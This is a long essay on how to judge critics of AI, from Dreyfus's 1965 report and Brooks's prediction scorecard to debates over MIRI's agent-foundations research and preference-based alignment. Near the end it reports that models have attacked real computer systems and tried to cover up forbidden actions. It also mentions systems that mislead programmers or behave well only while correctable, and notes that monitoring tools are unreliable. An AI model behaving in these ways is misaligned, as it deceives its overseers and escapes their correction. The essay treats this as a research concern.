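| Proving theorems where no general procedure exists | Intuition and calculation | 1996 for the Robbins problem in algebra; 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis | Search without learning, then a language model (Claude) with the proof checker Lean |
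| Complex patterns in noise | A search for regularities | About 2017 for recorded telephone conversations | Neural networks |

Digital computers eventually did all eight, so Dreyfus was wrong about their scope, but the first clear successes came about thirty years after he wrote. A funder in 1965 would have been right to heed him about the next decade or two, but not about what computers could ever do. Simon, by contrast, was right that a digital computer would become chess champion, but it took 40 years instead of the ten he had allowed.

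The diagnosis held up better than the predictions. In six of the eight cases, the successful method relied heavily on learning from examples, and people did not have to write down the skill as rules. The exceptions are chess in 1997 and the Robbins problem in 1996, both fully formal, where programs succeeded mainly by searching. Dreyfus had conceded that for finite games like chess his objection was "only a practical" one, since a machine could in principle calculate everything. Elsewhere he was less careful, and wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot."

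Go is the best example in Dreyfus's favor. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, then counted out variations from there. This looks a lot like "global intuition" combined with counting out. However, "intuition" is loose enough to describe almost any trained network, and Dreyfus thought the intuitive part would need a different kind of machine.

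His undated prediction about pattern recognition also deserves some credit. Neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and by 2016 related networks were transforming translation and go. But chess programs had already advanced without that breakthrough, and translation programs had improved a good deal in the 2000s by using statistics.

Dreyfus's diagnosis was weaker on pattern recognition. He quoted two researchers in the field, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who thought the main obstacle was that no program could invent its own features to look for. Dreyfus answered that even this view might be too optimistic. He knew of one program, by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler, that did generate and test its own features, but he didn't think it changed his assessment. Learned features turned out to be the solution, so Selfridge and Neisser had identified the obstacle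 better than he had.

He was also right that translation would require learning. He wrote that the only way to make a computer translate was to "program it to learn about the world". But he then argued that learning could not get around the problem, because a child learns words by sharing goals and activities with a teacher. He assumed that a machine would have to learn the same way.

His advice was sensible for its time. He suggested that a chess player who could have a machine count out moves in a promising area would be "a formidable opponent". Such partnerships did become very strong in the late 1990s and 2000s, before chess programs improved so much that a human partner added little.

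### Lighthill, Winograd and Brooks

Lighthill correctly diagnosed the combinatorial explosion, since nobody has made plain search work on large problems. But he also assumed that people would have to supply the rules of thumb for guiding a search, and a program can produce such guidance itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions in chess, go and shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules.

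Winograd and Flores's claim that nobody can fully describe the background to a conversation is a sound diagnosis of programs like SHRDLU. Their argument is much weaker when they extend the claim to all computers.

Brooks's remark that "the world is its own best model" is harder to classify because it is a slogan. It was good advice for building robots in the 1980s, but wrong as a claim that robots need no internal models. *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) credits the remark with laying the foundations of modern AI for robots, which is fair only if the remark is read as advice.

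### What a reader could have known

These claims are easy to sort now, so a better test of the method is whether someone could have judged Dreyfus's report in 1965. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the report with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had proposed that ten people spend two months working on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems.

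Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's critique without hindsight. The Dartmouth organizers had experience with computers, divided the problem into parts, and cited earlier work that had succeeded. Dreyfus was an outsider who contradicted the experts and relied largely on his own judgment. They concluded that the proposal deserved more trust by any reasonable standard. Dreyfus nevertheless turned out to be far more accurate. They thought he was often "right for the right reasons", especially about ambiguity, but went too far when he claimed that digital computers were near their limit.

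They found only a few hints of quality in Dreyfus's critique that a reader could have noticed in 1965. He knew the research well, and much of what he wrote about human thinking was specific enough to be wrong. They didn't think this justified believing him. They thought researchers in 1965 should instead have allowed that he might be right and watched whether the pattern he described, early success followed by stalling, continued.

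Their verdict on Dartmouth, that nobody had completed any of the tasks in the proposal, was reasonable in 2014 but is now out of date. Machines use language fluently and solve problems that only people could solve then. The Dartmouth organizers were much too optimistic about timing, but they were right that machines could do these things. Dreyfus attacked their other conjecture, that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Nobody has produced such a description, and machines gained these abilities without one.

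Armstrong and colleagues also looked at 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did. One reason Armstrong and colleagues gave is that some goals need new insights, which nobody can schedule. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude found twelve years later. On this view, Dreyfus was probably wise to leave out dates, though doing so made his predictions harder to score.

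Muehlhauser (2016) reached a similar verdict on Dreyfus in a study of what the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, could learn from past AI forecasts. He had expected to agree that Dreyfus was misinformed, partly because he doubted that a scholar of Heidegger would have much to say about computers. After reading the original report, he concluded that its criticism of 1960s methods was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers' replies often misrepresented the report.

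Muehlhauser guessed that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might have believed the early hype, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have been closer to the skeptics. He admitted that he could never read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next. But a reader can check the replies against Dreyfus's original text before anyone knows who is right.

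He read Dreyfus more generously on one point than the text supports. He took "digital computer" in the report to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. But in a footnote about machines that could handle non-formal activities, Dreyfus wrote, "We contend that such machines could not be digital computers." Dreyfus added that they would need the kind of flexibility Shannon had suggested, which points to different hardware.

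### The stopped clock

If three quarters of announced breakthroughs fail to arrive on time, a critic who rejects every announcement will be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about computers. A critic's record is evidence of insight only if it is better than this.

Dreyfus passes a weak version of the test because he did not always say no. He thought digital computers could handle eight of the sixteen activities in his table, including checkers and reading a typed page. Someone who said no to all sixteen would have been wrong about most of those eight immediately. Ten years later, Dreyfus's predictions still looked good because computers had not matched skilled people at most of the activities he doubted. Computers have since done those too, so he was right about eight of the sixteen, while someone who said no to them all would have been right about none.

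This comparison slightly overstates his foresight, because programs could already do most of the eight easy activities in 1965 and he was partly describing what he saw. His reasons are better evidence than his score, because they explained why checkers programs did well while translation programs stalled, which a lucky guess would not have done.

Predictions that AI will "never" do something are also hard to score, because a single success refutes them but no number of years without one can confirm them. They are easier to score as a series of claims, such as "not within ten years" and "not within thirty", each compared with the score of someone who always predicts failure. Dreyfus does well on the short periods and badly on the long ones.

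Skeptical forecasts can also be wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Nearly everyone, including AI experts and the general public, had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months was a good guess. Critics who dismissed optimistic claims about AI as hype in 2025 and 2026 would therefore have forecast badly, even though the same response would have served them well in the 1960s.

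### Brooks keeps score

Brooks has made it unusually easy to check him. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He has never changed the original wording. Each prediction has a label:

- **NET** means that something will happen no earlier than the given year.
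- **BY** means that it will happen by that year.
- **NIML**, for "not in my lifetime", means that it will not happen before 2050.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. In the middle of the year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he settled seven more predictions early and left 19 open.

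The labels strongly affect the score. A NET prediction fails only if something happens too soon, so it still counts as correct if the thing never happens. Brooks said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he will be right, but he admits that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". BY predictions are riskier for a skeptic, and Brooks has missed some. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused. In his introduction to that part of the update, he counts this among his correct predictions, though a few paragraphs later he says that he was too optimistic.

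Brooks sometimes bends his own rules, both against his predictions and in their favor. In 2018 he wrote that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the biggest US cities before 2028. He has since agreed to count taxis that get help from remote human operators, which makes that prediction easier to disprove. But he also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not quite what companies promised. He includes Waymo's taxi service because people help the cars from control centers and other workers come out to fix small problems, such as a door left open. The distinction is reasonable, but it also protects his prediction that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points would not exist before 2032, even though most passengers would probably say they have already used one.

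Brooks's prediction about AI shows how vagueness can help a forecaster. He expected a new "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and language models became that thing in 2023. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. A larger problem is that language models are a form of deep learning, so the prediction is correct only if a new kind of deep learning counts as "beyond" deep learning.

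His newer predictions are even less precise. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, but he gives no task or success rate that would settle it. His November essay *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026) suggests that current machine learning may "run out of steam", as steam power did around 1900 after two centuries of success. He says nobody knows when, so the claim can't be scored as a prediction, but it is a sensible reason for his advice to start working on other methods now.

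Marcus also grades his own predictions, and in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* he counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. The record of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, is one reason to want an outside check on such scores. Armstrong and colleagues split his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers, who judged a statement true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments. In one of his own reviews, Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, or 94%. Brooks has at least left his original wording in place, so others can grade his predictions themselves.

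### Hindsight and forgotten critics

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the event had ended and then asked how likely each possible ending had been. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had heard, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Readers of Dreyfus today have the same problem, because the predictions that came true stand out and the others look like minor mistakes.

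Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging a prediction only by its original wording and ignoring the author's later explanations. They also suggest imagining that someone else wrote it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If the argument then seems better or worse, the reader was judging the author. This would have helped the researchers who were angry with Dreyfus in 1965, and it would help his admirers now.

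People also tend to remember the critics who were right. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book attacking AI in 1961, four years before Dreyfus. He appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Muehlhauser objected that Taube never explains why this would stop a machine from being intelligent if it doesn't stop a brain. Taube also argued that words in different languages do not match one to one, so translation needs intuition, which computers lack. His conclusion about translation was close to Bar-Hillel's, but he gave little reason to think a computer could not have something like intuition. Muehlhauser read only four chapters, so the rest of the book may be better.

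The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a more famous argument from Gödel's theorem in the same year. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that the argument treats a real computer program as an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything its axioms imply. The best testable prediction they could extract from it was that advanced AI systems would have trouble with statements about themselves, which is far weaker than Lucas's conclusion that no machine can equal a mind.

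If we remember Dreyfus and forget Taube, outside critics will seem more reliable than they were. Optimists seem less reliable than they were, because people like to repeat their most embarrassing forecasts. A 1970 magazine article quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it and that the article was full of errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Dreyfus was right about the optimists he quoted, but many of their colleagues were more cautious.

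Some of the best skeptical remarks came from people hardly anyone remembers as critics of AI. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer, if properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. He gave no date, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who later chaired ALPAC, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Shannon made a more specific forecast in 1963. He wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons "within the next decade or two" unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain, though he thought the approach was important and had a long future. His forecast held up, since neural networks did not return to prominence until the mid-1980s.

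## How alignment theory should treat critics it cannot formalize

Critics are harder to judge while the argument is still going on, as it is in alignment theory. Researchers in this field try to describe, in general and often mathematical terms, what it takes for an AI system to pursue what people intend. The most mathematical part of the field, agent foundations, is the study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers, and much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Some critics think intelligence is too messy for such a theory, but they can't prove it, just as Dreyfus couldn't prove his diagnosis.

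Logical uncertainty is a typical problem in agent foundations. Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from its beliefs. Arithmetic settles whether the millionth decimal digit of pi is 7, so that claim must have a probability of 0 or 1, but someone who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly say 1 in 10. In 2016 MIRI researchers published an algorithm, logical induction, that assigns probabilities to such claims and improves them over time, but it needs far too much computing power to be practical. Other problems in agent foundations include how a program should choose when copies of it face the same choice, and how it could trust a successor more capable than itself.

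Agent foundations resembles logicist AI. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to settle how a program should represent facts before working out how it would find answers. Agent foundations researchers often start with a reasoner that has unlimited time and add the limits later. The best-known ideal, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and critics suspect that real AI systems will have as little to do with such ideals as language models do with the situation calculus.

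But the logicists were trying to build intelligent programs, while agent foundations researchers mostly want to understand programs that other people may build by other methods. The success of deep learning therefore doesn't refute their theories, though it makes them harder to connect to real systems.

Alignment theorists' main reply to critics is that nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system before one exists, and by then a failed experiment could be a catastrophe. A system might also behave well only while people can correct it. These are good reasons to develop some theory in advance, but they don't show that the theory should be about idealized reasoners.

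### Dewey's 10 percent

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, published his assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, and had settled for a simple one. In that simple case, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. The case adds that designers who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic.

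Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that MIRI's research would supply the account. He could not find any case of someone using a complete set of axioms to explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The work had little support among AI researchers, including those who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason as people do, using human examples and feedback. He gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives. Those odds were enough for him to want some of the research to continue, partly because hardly anyone else would fund it.

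Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, answered with an example from programming. In the early 1970s the designers of the C language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This seemingly small choice was still causing security holes decades later, and Soares expected some early decisions in AI design to be similar. He did not expect anyone to prove a whole system safe. He cited the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents for useful basic theory. These are good reasons to think about foundations early, but Dewey had been looking for a case where axioms prevented a mistake, and the C example is not one.

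Dewey then asked for an example of a failure that one of MIRI's research topics would address. MIRI listed several kinds, such as a system misleading its programmers because their false beliefs help it reach its objective. But it added that there is usually no simple link between one research problem and one failure, because a better general understanding should help with many failures. Dewey said he needed to think more about this, and neither side said it had changed its mind.

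Dewey's preferred alternative has since become normal practice, as developers train language models on human writing and human judgments. That supports his forecast about which methods would fit real systems, but doesn't settle whether they will be enough for systems much more capable than people.

### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described a way of thinking he did not share, which he called *realism about rationality*. A wiki page on the dispute, *Something like realism about rationality*, quotes his definition: "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, for a planet as for a billiard ball. A rabbit's evolutionary fitness depends on its whole body and its surroundings, so nobody can write a simple formula for it. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, and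 this was a large part of why he doubted agent foundations.

One reply used the example of early astronomers arguing about the planets. Some insist that planets must follow a simple curve and guess that it is a circle, while others say nature is too complicated for that. The first group is wrong about the circle, but its successors find the real law. Ngo answered that the story would go differently for people trying to learn what makes startups succeed, because they do better by experimenting than by writing elegant equations.

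Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, objected that Ngo had misidentified the point of disagreement. He was fairly happy to compare rationality to fitness, since biologists still need the theory of evolution. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought a theory like that was not enough for engineering. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can ignore the circuits that do the adding, because the result is almost always right. People can build many layers of ideas only if each layer is that dependable. A rougher theory can still explain what it directly describes, as evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But Shah thought MIRI's theories were too many layers away from real machine learning for a rough version to help much.

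Demski accepted this as a better account of where they differed. It also turned a dispute about mindsets into the more testable question of whether anyone can find a theory of rationality precise enough to build on.

Ngo's post did persuade one reader who had expected a simple theory of intelligence. The reader noticed that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps and fits in a few lines. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 are more complicated still. A very capable mind might be complicated in the same way. The reply was that the schoolbook method is already efficient by the usual theoretical standard, so the theory of a problem can be simple even when its best solutions are not.

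Two years later, riceissa (2020) tried to map the debate in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (HRAD stands for MIRI's phrase "highly reliable agent designs") and found that "it's not even clear what the disagreement is about". Some supporters say only that the research improves our understanding of topics relevant to safety. Others say that alignment is hopeless while people are this confused about agency, or that it requires a precise theory. An objection to one of these positions may not apply to the others.

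Ngo's change of mind was the clearest. He has since written that he now holds something very close to the view he once criticized. He argues that a subject can look hopelessly messy simply because nobody understands it yet, as motion did before Newton and life did before Darwin. These examples show that a messy-looking subject can turn out to have a simple theory, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people remember the subjects that turned out to be simple. Demski had moved a little in the other direction and was trying to break the ideal of a perfect agent into more realistic parts.

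### A comparison with Lacan

In 2026, a researcher new to alignment who had studied French philosophy in college compared agent foundations to continental philosophy in a post on the forum LessWrong. The main example was the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who wrote about desire and the self in notation that looks like algebra. The researcher worried that agent foundations, like Lacan, uses notation to make loose ideas look exact.

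One example was Andrew Critch's work on boundaries, which began with everyday cases, such as an employee who keeps work separate from private life. Critch later defined a boundary using a version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off one part of the world from another. If a phone were the only link between the employee's office and home, someone who knew everything that passed through it would learn nothing more about the home by watching the office. The critic liked the informal idea but thought the mathematics made it seem more precise than it was.

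Whether this is fair depends on what the definition does. McCarthy and Hayes learned something when they tried to write an axiom about having the combination to a safe. A definition of boundaries would be worth having if it revealed a distinction missing from the everyday word, or identified a boundary inside an AI system that researchers could test.

Commenters pointed out that the critic accused the field of both lacking rigor and formalizing too much, without explaining how the two charges fit together. They also noted that the critic blamed the wordy style of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, although his technical writing on alignment is often concise. Another commenter defended abstract work, arguing that experiments on superintelligence are impossible. The critic largely accepted this, and the two agreed that preventing superintelligence for now matters more than either kind of research.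 The commenter did not feel able to judge the comparison with continental philosophy. Someone else objected that current systems still give some information about the kind of superintelligence people are heading toward. The defender of abstract work replied that an AI might invent an entirely different kind of AI, but the objector thought the starting point would still matter.

The most useful comment came from someone who had given a talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo. The speaker argued that theories meant to apply to any agent should apply to language models, which have been available for years. Researchers could study how a model updates its beliefs, or whether it forms the concepts that one theory predicts all capable minds will share. But in most of the papers the speaker had seen, researchers asked models for opinions on decision puzzles, which requires no theory of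 agency. The speaker thought it would be exciting either to apply the theories to models successfully or to find out why the mathematics doesn't help.

### Choosing what to do with an objection

A theorist could refuse to engage until the critic supplies a formal statement. This filters out a lot of confusion and produces objections that people can check. But researchers can then solve the formal version and ignore the wider point, as many did with the Yale shooting problem. The demand can also distort what a critic means, as Agre found when colleagues heard his criticism as a proposal for another program. And a critic who objects that something can't be formalized couldn't meet the demand without disproving the objection.

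Another policy is to weigh critics by their standing. This is a reasonable way to decide which objections to read first, since nobody has time to study them all and experts usually know more, but it is a poor reason to ignore the rest. Dewey relied on standing when he gave a lot of weight to his technical advisors. But Armstrong and colleagues found that standing would have led a reader in 1965 to trust the Dartmouth organizers over Dreyfus. Dewey noticed a similar problem in philosophy, where he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication. He did not excuse AI researchers' lack of interest in the same way, because in philosophy he had talked to a few people who had studied the work seriously and thought well of it.

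Theorists usually do better to ask what should go wrong if the critic is right, and then to look for that failure where it is easy to check. The critic needs only a prediction that could turn out to be false, not a theory or a rival program. Theorists would often have to help work out the prediction, much as Papert separated Dreyfus's claims before attacking them. They should also get the critic to agree to the test beforehand, since they could easily test a convenient misreading of the criticism.

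Asking critics which failures they predict has limits. Moral objections may not predict any. Some technical objections concern systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to misbehave, so finding no failures in a weaker system is poor evidence that a more powerful one will behave well. Searching for failures also takes time away from other work. But theorists should be willing to answer the same question. Dewey asked it of MIRI, and "it will help in general" is hard to check, whether it comes from a theorist or a critic.

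### Can a ranking capture what people value?

In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the assumption that human values amount to preferences that an AI system should satisfy. In its simplest form, the assumption is that each person has a fixed ranking of all possible outcomes. If the ranking is complete and consistent, and meets some conditions on how people treat gambles, one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, and describe the person as maximizing the average utility they expect.

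Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences alone leave out too much, because people construct them from values such as friendship and fairness, which may have no common scale, and revise them as they think. They suggest aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects could agree on.

Suppose someone can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician. If their ranking of the options is complete, having no preference means the two careers are exactly tied, so adding $1,000 a year to the doctor's salary would have to break the tie. Most people in this position would still be undecided, so their indecision isn't a tie.

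Part of this objection is easy to formalize. We can score each option on income and creative freedom, and say that the person prefers one option to another exactly when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The person then prefers the better-paid medical job to the ordinary one, but has no preference between either job and music. A defender of complete rankings can answer that such a person is open to exploitation. The person might trade the better-paid job for music, and then music for the ordinary medical job, ending up $1,000 a year worse off. But they can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up. Elliott Thornley has proposed building such preference gaps into AI systems, so that they have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later.

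A defender could instead describe the outcomes in more detail. Someone who takes a slice of cake from a full plate but leaves the last slice isn't inconsistent if "taking the last slice" is a separate outcome. This is reasonable in moderation, but with enough detail a ranking can fit any behavior and so predict none, much as Vera and Simon's definition of "symbol" was broad enough to include Pengi.

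A third reply is that the ranking doesn't have to be right. Dewey quoted Paul Christiano's argument that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want an AI to kill them. A system with a roughly correct understanding would ask before doing anything drastic, and the answers would improve that understanding. The objection therefore matters for alignment only if it implies a failure that asking more questions would not fix.

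Current training methods offer a cheap place to look. Developers often show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a score r to each answer so that the probability of preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two thirds of people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, two thirds prefer the detailed one to a friendly one, and two thirds prefer the friendly one to the brief one. To match each result, the preferred answer's score must be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. But the three comparisons form a cycle, so the gaps must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however much data the developers collect.

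This shows that one score can fail for a group, but it doesn't show that any individual lacks a ranking. Three equal groups of people with perfectly consistent rankings can produce exactly these numbers. A fair test has to follow individuals:

1. Ask the same people to compare options on several occasions and in different contexts, and let them say that they can't choose. Include pairs in which one option has become slightly better.
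2. Fit one model that gives each person a single fixed score for every option, and another that allows several scores and changes with context.
3. Compare how well the models predict choices that neither has seen, and check whether the gap shrinks as the data grow.
4. Have an AI system choose on people's behalf using each model, and ask them afterward, once they have had time to think, whether they endorse the results.

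If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, small improvements to one option will often fail to end people's indecision, and the single score will keep performing worse than the alternatives as the data grow. People will also reject more of the choices made with it, for reasons the score leaves out. Inconsistencies that looked like random noise would count against them, as would people settling into stable, complete rankings after some thought. People might also accept choices made with the single score just as often as choices made without it. The objection could then be true of people and still make little difference to how anyone should build an assistant.

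In the meantime, theorists can keep working on utility, though they would be sensible to mark which results assume a complete ranking and check which of them still hold without one. Relying on a safety plan that works only if the ranking is complete and the system has learned it correctly would be unwise, at least until someone has run tests like these.

### Two shifts in practice

OpenAI now has to deal with a similar problem in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. When it reorganized the document on October 29, 2026, OpenAI wrote in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. This is close to what Winograd and Flores showed with the water in the eggplant, since no list of instructions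 covers every reason someone might have for asking.

The new text also warns against the opposite mistake. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and so replaces their judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This fits the view that people partly form their preferences as they deliberate. If those preferences were already fixed and the model were only uncertain about them, a confident enough prediction would be a good reason to act on it.

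Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's new Spec to be similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most of the rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The company still writes rules, but it writes them in ordinary language for a model that has already learned a great deal about people, whereas the logicists wrote axioms for systems that lacked this knowledge.

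The other shift is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

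This is some evidence against making safety wait for a complete theory. But the parallel with logicist AI is loose, because interpretability was always experimental and nobody on these teams was trying to write intelligence down as axioms. Lindsey gives urgent practical reasons for the change. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading it. The team is still studying how models think, at several levels of abstraction, and does not consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

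These incidents also bear on the argument that theory must come first. Dewey expected that if ignorance of the foundations was dangerous, at least some informative failures would appear before systems became extremely powerful. Such failures have appeared, so researchers can already learn something about misaligned behavior from experiments. It is unclear whether the failures show a need for MIRI's kind of theory, and nobody can rule out others that will give no early warning.

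### When the critic says "never"

Taking informal critics seriously can also go wrong. Some people dismiss alignment research because they think AI will never be capable enough to need it, and several of their examples of what AI can't do have turned out to be wrong. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known skeptic of AI takeover, said on a podcast that no machine trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table moves the object resting on it. By the following year, language models were answering questions of this kind correctly.

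LeCun's diagnosis was that text leaves out much of what people learn from living in the physical world. That may still help explain why robots struggle with dishes and laundry. Rejecting it because of the table example would be a mistake, just as it was a mistake to reject Dreyfus's diagnosis because of a chess game. But LeCun's claim about scope failed, and the conclusion that alignment research is unnecessary depends on that claim.

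LeCun's error did not vindicate agent foundations either. The models that proved him wrong learned from huge amounts of text, and their builders did not need a theory of ideal reasoning. But the error does matter for planning. If a safety researcher believes that AI will never do something and it does so a year later, the work that should have come first hasn't been started, whereas preparing for an ability that arrives late mostly wastes time and money. We should therefore ask both the critic who says that AI can't do something and the critic who says that a theory can't work what we would expect to see, and by when, if they were wrong.
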